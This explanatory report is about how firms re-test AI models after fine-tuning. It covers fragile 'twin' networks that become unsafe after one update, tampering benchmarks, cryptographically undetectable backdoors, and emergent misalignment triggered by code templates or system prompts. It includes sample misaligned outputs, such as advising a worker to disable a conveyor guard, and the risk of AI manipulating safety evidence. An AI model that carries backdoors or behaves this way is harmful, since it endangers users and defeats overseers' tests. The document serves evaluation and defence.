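| Output for x = 1 before → after | 1 → 1.0201 | 1 → 2.0002 |

The large first weight in the lopsided network makes the second weight double in one step. Suppose any output above 5 is forbidden when the input is 3. Both networks output 3 before the update. Afterwards, the balanced network outputs 3.06 and the lopsided one outputs 6.0006, although the training example did not use an input of 3. If the lopsided network's weights had started at 100 and 0.01, its output for an input of 1 would have jumped to about 101.

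The general proof replaces the two weights with two matrices near the end of a network. For any invertible matrix *A*:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

The right-hand side is a different set of weights that computes the same function. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose *A* so that one step on the update data makes the network give a forbidden output of their choice. Every robustly aligned network therefore has a twin that behaves identically before the update and misbehaves after it. A black-box test run before the update must give the same result for both networks, even with unlimited questions.

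The proof assumes squared error, though the team expects the result to extend to other measures, and it updates only the two final matrices. The network must make some error on the update data, because otherwise the step would change nothing, and its activations on that data must overlap somewhat with its activations on the forbidden input. With a wider network, one twin can hide more forbidden outputs, and the number can grow in proportion to the width.

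### Fragile language models

The theorem shows that such twins exist, but not that they occur in practice. To see whether language models can behave this way, Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They updated the ordinary and fragile versions with one gradient step on harmless data. The table gives results for Llama. Safety is the share of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. The last column shows how well the fragile version recalled facts about invented people that it had supposedly forgotten.

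| Data for the update | Ordinary version: safety | Fragile version: safety | Fragile version: correct trivia answers | Fragile version: forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.526 | 1.000 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0 |

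The fragile Mistral's safety score fell from 0.948 to 0.044 after the Alpaca update. The ordinary Mistral had a lower score before any update, 0.852, but no update took it below 0.786.

The team had prepared the fragile versions for the Alpaca dataset. Other Alpaca examples had almost the same effect, Dolly had much of it, and the mathematics problems had very little. At a tenth of the main step size, the team could not produce the effect, and the versions it made were already visibly unsafe before any update.

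The ordinary versions stayed stable, so these results are no reason to expect an ordinary model to collapse after one step. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training produces fragile models, but they think milder forms of this fragility may occur naturally, such as misalignment after many harmless updates. That would fit the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which usually involves far more than one step.

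The fragile language models also did not behave exactly like the ordinary ones, so a broad enough test might have distinguished them. The team replies that someone making a fragile model could make it pass any particular benchmark. A good score on a public benchmark is therefore weaker evidence when the model comes from a supplier the buyer has no reason to trust.

### Predicting the effect from the weights

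The theorem applies only to tests that look at outputs before the update. An inspector who could read the weights of the two small networks would see at once that one was lopsided and could calculate how the update would change it.

In a model with billions of weights, this is much harder. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to predict the damage from how sensitive a model's safe behaviour is to changes in its weights. They argue that this sensitivity is concentrated in a small number of directions. An unrelated update may at first move the weights in other directions and do no harm. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can turn towards the sensitive directions. The distance moved along them then grows with the square of training time *t*, as it does for an accelerating car. Because the loss of alignment grows with the square of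 that distance, the two effects combine:

loss of alignment grows at least in proportion to *t*⁴

Training for twice as long makes the loss 16 times as large, and training for five times as long makes it 625 times as large. A loss too small to measure after 10 steps could be serious after 50. This is a reason not to infer much from a clean test a few steps into training.

The result holds only early in training and only if the gradient turns in that direction, a condition that takes too much computation to check in a large model. The simplest form of the theory also assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned. The team's experiments tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but not whether the loss follows the fourth-power rule.

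An *overlap score* measures how far a change in weights lies along the sensitive directions. In tests with full fine-tuning of two small models, the score was clearly higher for datasets that damaged safety than for harmless ones, except for one damaging set of 100 selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to the damage, so an inspector can't yet rely on it for the most common kind of fine-tuning.

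### Trying the update on a copy

A more dependable approach is to apply the update to a copy of the model and test the copy. If a firm already has its training data, it can run the planned update on the copy and release that copy if the tests go well. If the data will change from month to month, the firm needs trial data that resembles what it expects to use. A poor choice could mislead it. In Bakman and colleagues' results, the fragile Llama had a safety score of 0.923 after training on mathematics problems, so a trial with those problems would not have warned the firm about the effect of training on general instructions.

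A developer whose customers will fine-tune the model has a harder task, because it can't know what data they will use. It can try many kinds of change and look for the worst result. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, provide software and a standard procedure for this:

1. Choose a model and a type of change, such as harmless fine-tuning, malicious fine-tuning or interference with activations.
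2. For each type of fine-tuning, make 40 trial runs with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps.
3. Score each changed copy from 0 to 1 on how much usable help it gives with harmful requests, and test its general ability.
4. Discard copies that have lost more than 10% of their ability, and report the most harmful of the rest.

The last step is there because a badly damaged model may comply with harmful requests without giving any useful help. When the team selected runs by harmfulness alone, the score of one version of Qwen3-8B on a test of academic knowledge fell from 59% to 18%.

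The team applied nine types of change to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For every model, at least one change raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so larger models do not seem to be safer in this respect. Harmless fine-tuning on text from books also increased harmfulness, but much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless changes and 0.85 after malicious ones.

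Some developers train models to resist such changes. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of these defences, and none reliably withstood the full set of changes while preserving the model's abilities. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious changes was within 0.04 of an undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' academic test scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1 before any tampering. A supplier's claim that its model resists tampering therefore does not remove the need to test it.

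Each of these scores is the worst of up to 40 runs, so a firm that fine-tunes a model once with sensible settings will usually see less damage. But a few clean trials are weak evidence of safety. If one run in 20 goes wrong, three independent trials will all come out clean 86% of the time, and 40 will all come out clean 13% of the time.

The scores can also make small models look more resistant than they are. After malicious changes, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the largest 0.84, but both refused about equally often. The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were less detailed and convincing.

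The firm must also make sure its tests work as well on the changed copy as on the original. An automatic grader may misread answers whose style has changed. To detect this, *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends running the same grader on the model's answers to harmless prompts. It also recommends repeating the safety tests in every language the model will be used in, including languages absent from the training data, and having a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which version produced them.

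Trial updates can also provide information about a model that nobody plans to change. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that models easier to break by some kinds of tampering also tended to be easier to break with held-out hostile prompts.

None of this helps with answers the supervisor can't judge, such as the logistics firm's very large programs. Those still need a comparison with the reference model or a specialist.

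### Planted behaviour that inspection cannot find

A trial update may also fail to reveal a backdoor, because the tests of the copy still have to include the trigger to expose it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases finding a backdoor by reading the weights is also impossible in any realistic amount of time.

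They studied *classifiers*, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants a way to get any application approved by making small changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

One of their methods works on any classifier. The company adds a routine that changes the decision if the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the private key, nobody can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even by reading the weights. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, as most cryptography does. However, an inspector who reads the weights might notice the routine.

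The other method also hides the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The company trains the network exactly as agreed but takes the random numbers from a rigged source. No efficient inspection can then distinguish the network from one built with truly random numbers, assuming that certain mathematical problems, mostly about grids of points called lattices, are hard to solve. The proof does not cover today's language models, which have many layers and normally have the weights in all of them trained.

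Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a counterpart to Bakman's result. Anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that it computes the same function but no gradient step changes it. A backdoor in such a network would survive any fine-tuning meant to remove it. The owner would probably notice, though, that fine-tuning had no effect on anything else either.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to networks with many layers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing, provided that the first layer compresses its input enough. Their result has three conditions:

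- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that shortens the input.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and large ones cause large changes.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which could help a harmful input pass as harmless. It does not make a chatbot write dangerous text. Bogdanov and colleagues mention that other researchers have designed undetectable backdoors for language models, but these depend on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use.

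*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports a limit on what an attacker can hide if they can influence a model only through the labels in poisoned training data. The model has to learn from those labels which inputs count as triggers, so an inspector with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the inspector to learn, the attacker's training will fail too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the inspector could learn the rule for every backdoor that worked.

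However, the inspector needs examples of the trigger to begin with, and investigations usually lack them. The result does not apply if the attacker sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It also concerns working out the trigger rule rather than finding out whether a backdoor exists.

A firm could instead try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the inspector has the model's full description and must decide whether a given input is a trigger. The attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, because otherwise no defence would be possible. Under this rule, the inspector can succeed efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Given certain cryptographic assumptions,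 the inspector can't always do so for programs in general.

It may even be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with an addition program that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of those two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be correct. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular question gains nothing, because the user never relies on that question.

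The method requires no access to the weights and no assumptions about how the attacker altered the model. But it works only if the right answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The proofs cover a few such patterns, including answers close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. When the input is a request for a large program, there is no obvious equivalent of adding and subtracting a random number.

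## Choosing what to re-test and acting on the result

A firm can't run every kind of test on every kind of request each time it changes a model, so it has to choose which combinations to test. It should also decide in advance which results will stop a release, because a team under pressure can usually find a reason to discount a bad result.

Suppose the logistics firm also has a staff assistant that answers questions, drafts letters and writes programs. The firm's reviewers have approved it and stored a reference model. An engineer then fine-tunes the assistant on 6,000 examples from company records. The new version passes the standard tests, and the firm gives it to 5% of staff as a trial. A week later, a security specialist finds insecure code in 1,200 (20%) of the training examples.

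The release manager moves the trial users back to the reference model the same day. Nobody knows yet whether the new version is harmful, but switching back is cheap and finding out will take time. The firm then works through these steps:

| Step | Who does it | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the hashes of both models and preserve the training data | Operations engineer | A hash doesn't match, or the reference model is missing |
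| 2. Trace the bad examples and list possible triggers | Security specialist, with the engineer who trained the model | Nobody can explain how the examples got in |
| 3. Rerun the original tests on both versions | Tester from outside the training team | The new version fails more often than chance would explain |
| 4. Test both versions with the possible triggers | The same tester | One confirmed serious failure |
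| 5. Compare both versions on work the reviewers can't judge | Security specialist | A harmful difference, or one the specialist can't assess |
| 6. Decide whether to release | Release manager | Any of the results above, or a missing one |

The first two steps come first because their results can change all the others. Without a sound reference model, the firm has nothing to compare the new version with. If nobody can explain the bad examples, the firm has to consider tampering, and a tamperer may have chosen a trigger unrelated to code.

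Here the hashes match, and the engineer traces the code to an archive of old training exercises. In step 3, both versions pass all 1,000 tests.

### What 1,000 clean tests rule out

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 1,000 tests, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*. A single failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

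This holds only if the tests are a random sample of real requests and the graders recognise every failure. The firm also has to count every attempt. If it trained ten versions that each failed 0.3% of the time, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them passed all 1,000 tests.

The limit also applies only to the checked region. Suppose the reviewers can judge 60% of what staff use the assistant for. The tests say nothing about the other 40%, so the limit for all use is:

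0.6 × 0.3% + 0.4 × 100% = 40.2%

There is no reason to think the assistant fails on every unchecked request, but the tests don't rule it out. Another 1,000 clean tests of the same kind would lower the limit only to 40.1%.

Testing can miss a rare trigger even within the checked region. In the experiment that mixed 20% insecure code with ordinary chat, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under a coding prompt. If one request in 1,000 contains such a trigger, the overall failure rate is 0.0223%, far below the 0.3% limit, but 50,000 requests a day would still produce about 11 misaligned answers.

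| Tests | Failure rate per test | Chance that 1,000 tests find a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests, 1 in 1,000 with the trigger | 0.0223% | 20% | About 13,400 |
| Trigger in every test | 22.3% | Almost 100% | 12 |
| Trigger in every test, after corrective training | 0.41% | 98% | About 730 |

The last row uses the rate that remained in GPT-4o after training on 10,000 good examples. After trying to repair a model, a firm therefore needs many more tests than before, even if it knows the trigger.

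### Finding the likely triggers

Twelve tests are enough only if the tester guesses the trigger. The best way for the specialist to look for it is to compare the bad training data with the good data. Anything common in the bad examples and rare in the good ones could be the trigger, including the subject, the format, the user's stated reason for the request and the system prompt.

Format is easy to overlook because it seems unrelated to behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that asking for an answer as a Python string could bring out misalignment even when only 5% of the training mix was insecure code. A stated purpose can also be a trigger. The same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, then told it they were preparing class materials. On average, 7.1% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, although the researchers also told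 it that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The same prompt had almost no effect on models trained on secure code. It also had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, so a list of triggers from one model may not suit another.

The tester should include every system prompt that operators use or plan to use, because a prompt that was harmless with the reference model may not be harmless with its successor. Dubiński and colleagues tried a prompt that was nearly the same as the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025. It did not misalign the original GPT-4.1, but it produced especially high rates of misalignment in versions trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt.

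If the firm used inoculation prompts, the tester should add those prompts, close variants and their opposites to the re-test. A tester with access to the model's activations can rank the candidate prompts by the similarity that Kwon and colleagues measured.

Suppose the firm's list has four formats, five subjects and three system prompts, which makes 60 combinations. Testing each one 12 times takes 720 tests, fewer than the 1,000 random tests that found nothing. If one combination makes the model fail 22.3% of the time, its 12 tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. For the same chance of finding a trigger that causes failure only 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 tests per combination, or 3,540 in all.

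The 12 tests should use different questions. After corrective training, one GPT-4o model still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers under the coding prompt, but only to two of the eight standard questions. If an average rate of 22.3% came from two questions that drew misaligned answers 89% of the time and six that never did, someone who picked one question at random and asked it 12 times would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding the problem.

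The tester also has to test the exact copy that the firm will release. Dubiński and colleagues trained several models that differed only in random seed. Given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler, while others claimed to be him in up to 90% of answers.

Grading rules that suit research may not suit a business. In several of their experiments, Dubiński and colleagues left out answers that contained code, because they wanted to measure misalignment outside programming. A firm that did the same with a coding assistant would discard the answers it most needs to check. Automatic graders also raise false alarms, so a person should confirm each serious failure. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would flag about seven out of 720.

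In the invented case, the new version gives 29 misaligned answers and the reference model gives none. Of the 29, 26 occur when the model has to answer inside a code template. One of the 29 tells a warehouse worker to switch off the guard on a conveyor belt. The release stops at step 4. The firm now knows that the code template can trigger misaligned answers, so any replacement has to pass a test that uses it.

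### Work that the supervisor can't judge

The very large programs are still unchecked, and here a few expert reviews are worth more than thousands of ordinary tests. If a security specialist examines 30 randomly chosen programs and finds no failures, the 95% limit for the unchecked region is 9.5%. The limit for all use falls from 40.2% to about 4%. (Two separate limits now have to hold, so the firm can be only about 90% confident in the combined figure.)

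**Experts** are the most direct solution, but reading even one program of 300,000 lines could take weeks. Comparing the two versions' programs helps by showing the expert which parts to read. Experts also miss things. The firm can find out how many by having another specialist hide known faults in sound programs. If the expert finds 40 of 50 hidden faults, the detection rate is about 80%, and the limit for the unchecked region rises to:

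9.5% ÷ 0.8 = 11.9%

For all use, it becomes about 5%. That estimate is still optimistic if planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. With only 50 planted faults, the true detection rate could also be as low as 66%.

AI assistants are much cheaper and can read the whole program. In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, an assistant made people more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. AI auditors have found many planted behaviours in other models but missed most of the best-concealed ones. Intermediate supervisors have helped only a little.

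An assistant may also share the fault it is looking for, so the firm should not use the changed model, or another model trained on the same archive, to review the changed model's work. Asking the assistant for the line where a check is missing is safer than asking for a verdict on the whole program, because a reviewer can look at the line. The firm should also run the hidden-fault test on the reviewer and the assistant together.

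Developers expect this problem to get harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a level of risk at which a model can insert software flaws subtle enough to survive expert review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that when AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, an AI system could have manipulated the evidence. At that point, a developer who asks a stronger model for help has to decide whether to trust that model.

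**Tasks with checkable answers** can be graded without anyone reading or judging the code. The firm can run each large program with invented customer accounts and have software try to open every record from an account that should have no access. The software tries only the routes someone thought of, so it can miss others. A model could also behave differently on tasks that look like tests, so the tasks should resemble ordinary requests.

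**Restricting use** is the only option that needs no new way of judging. If the assistant writes only programs short enough for the reviewers to read, the limit of 0.3% applies to everything it does. The firm gives up 40% of the use, which may be the most valuable part, and has to enforce the restriction. If 2% of the remaining requests are for programs too long to check, the limit rises to 2.3%.

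A mixture makes the most sense for the logistics firm. It can restrict the assistant at first, run the automatic access tests on large programs, and let staff use the assistant for those programs only after the specialist has reviewed a sample.

### Going back, retraining and releasing again

**Returning to the reference model** is the best first response because it is quick and the firm already knows how that model behaves. The firm should rehearse the switch, since OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. Going back doesn't undo what the new version did. Programs it wrote during the trial are still in use, and notes it saved may reach the reference model through stored memory. The firm has to find and review both. The reference model may also have faults in the unchecked region, where nobody approved its behavior.

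**Retraining** is necessary if the firm still wants what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. It can train the faulty version further on good examples, or start again from the reference model with cleaner data. Starting again costs more, but further training left some failures in place in experiments. The cleaning is unlikely to be perfect. If reviewers find 90% of the 1,200 bad examples, the other 120 make up 2.4% of the remaining data. That may not be safe, since 5% was enough to cause conditional misalignment in one experiment. Dropping the whole archive is better than removing bad examples one by one, especially as reviewers are most likely to miss flaws in long programs.

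**Releasing in stages** limits the harm from a failure that the tests missed. Suppose the firm sends 1% of its 50,000 daily requests to a new version for ten days. With the rare trigger described earlier, the new version would give about one bad answer in that time, compared with 11 a day after a full release. However, a trial with no reported failures is only weak evidence that the version is safe. The chance of at least one bad answer is 67%, but if staff report only one in five, the chance that the firm hears of any is about 20%. The firm should therefore still run the trigger tests before the trial.

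**Limiting permissions** makes failures less harmful but not less common. The assistant might be allowed to draft programs but not install them, or to read delivery schedules but not customer records. This is the only one of the four responses that helps against failures nobody can recognise, provided the limit is enforced technically. Requiring a person to approve each program adds little if that person can't judge it.

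The logistics firm keeps the reference model in service and retrains from it without the archive. The tester repeats the 720 trigger tests with new questions, because the old ones may have influenced how the engineer chose the new data. The tester also runs 730 tests with the code template, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate is 0.41%. None of the tests shows a failure, and neither do any of the specialist's 30 reviews.

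The release manager approves the new version for 1% of requests, then 10%, then all of them, but does not allow it to install programs. After one confirmed serious failure at any stage, the firm moves all users back to the reference model. If the trigger tests had failed again, the firm would have kept the reference model and looked for another cause.

### What rules and company policies count as a new model

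The main rules for general-purpose and frontier models would probably not have required any of these tests.

In the European Union, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become its "provider", with duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines behind this answer are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it can impose fines.

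According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a modification that meets the one-third threshold is presumed to do so. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the computing power used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of a fixed figure, which is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission judges significance case by case and expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

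The logistics firm's fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold. Suppose its 6,000 examples contain 3 million tokens and the original model was trained on 15 trillion. If each token took the same amount of computing power, the fine-tuning used one five-millionth of the original total. It would have to be about 1.7 million times larger to reach a third.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by that developer never creates a new model. The developer's existing duties continue, including keeping documentation up to date and, for models with systemic risk, evaluating them and reporting serious incidents.

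The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closer to basing its requirements on what changed in a model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, and leaves large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide what counts as one.

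Computing power still determines who is covered. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. A customer that only fine-tunes such a model would not normally count as a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the customer itself used or intends to use. The risks covered are also far larger than those from a missing access check, involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under the clause on unauthorised changes, even tampering with a frontier model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury.

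An older California law has a lower threshold. According to the legislature's summary of SB 53, that law requires developers to post documentation about training data if they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to the public. This might lead someone to look at the data sooner, but the law doesn't require testing the model.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California still needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the state has created a voluntary scheme for accredited auditors but does not require developers to use them. In September 2026, the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory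 independent verification.

Company policies also focus on severe risks. Under its May 2026 framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by the EU act if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such reasons include further training that materially changes what the model can do, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. When it releases an updated model, it "may" run lighter evaluations.

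Under the version of its policy in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release. Between reports, a public release requires a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. For models used inside the company, a significant rise in the risk from misalignment is enough to require one. If an update made a public model less trustworthy but no more capable, the analysis could therefore wait for the next report, although Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe safety tests, when it launches new models. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to update these cards after substantially modifying a model.

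Thresholds based on computing power are a reasonable way to decide who should file a full report on a new model. A company can work out before training whether a rule will apply, and small firms avoid paperwork meant for the largest developers. SB 53 requires the state to consider factors like these when it reviews the law's definitions each year from 2027, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

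The thresholds are a poor way to decide when to re-test an old model, because changes that come nowhere near them have altered a model's behaviour or could do so. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o after training on 6,000 examples. Adding a line to a system prompt, connecting a tool or quantizing a cache requires no training at all.

A firm can adopt a simpler rule and run at least a short comparison with the reference model after any change to the weights, system prompt, tools or serving software. How much more the firm tests should depend on what the model is allowed to do and how much of its work nobody can check.
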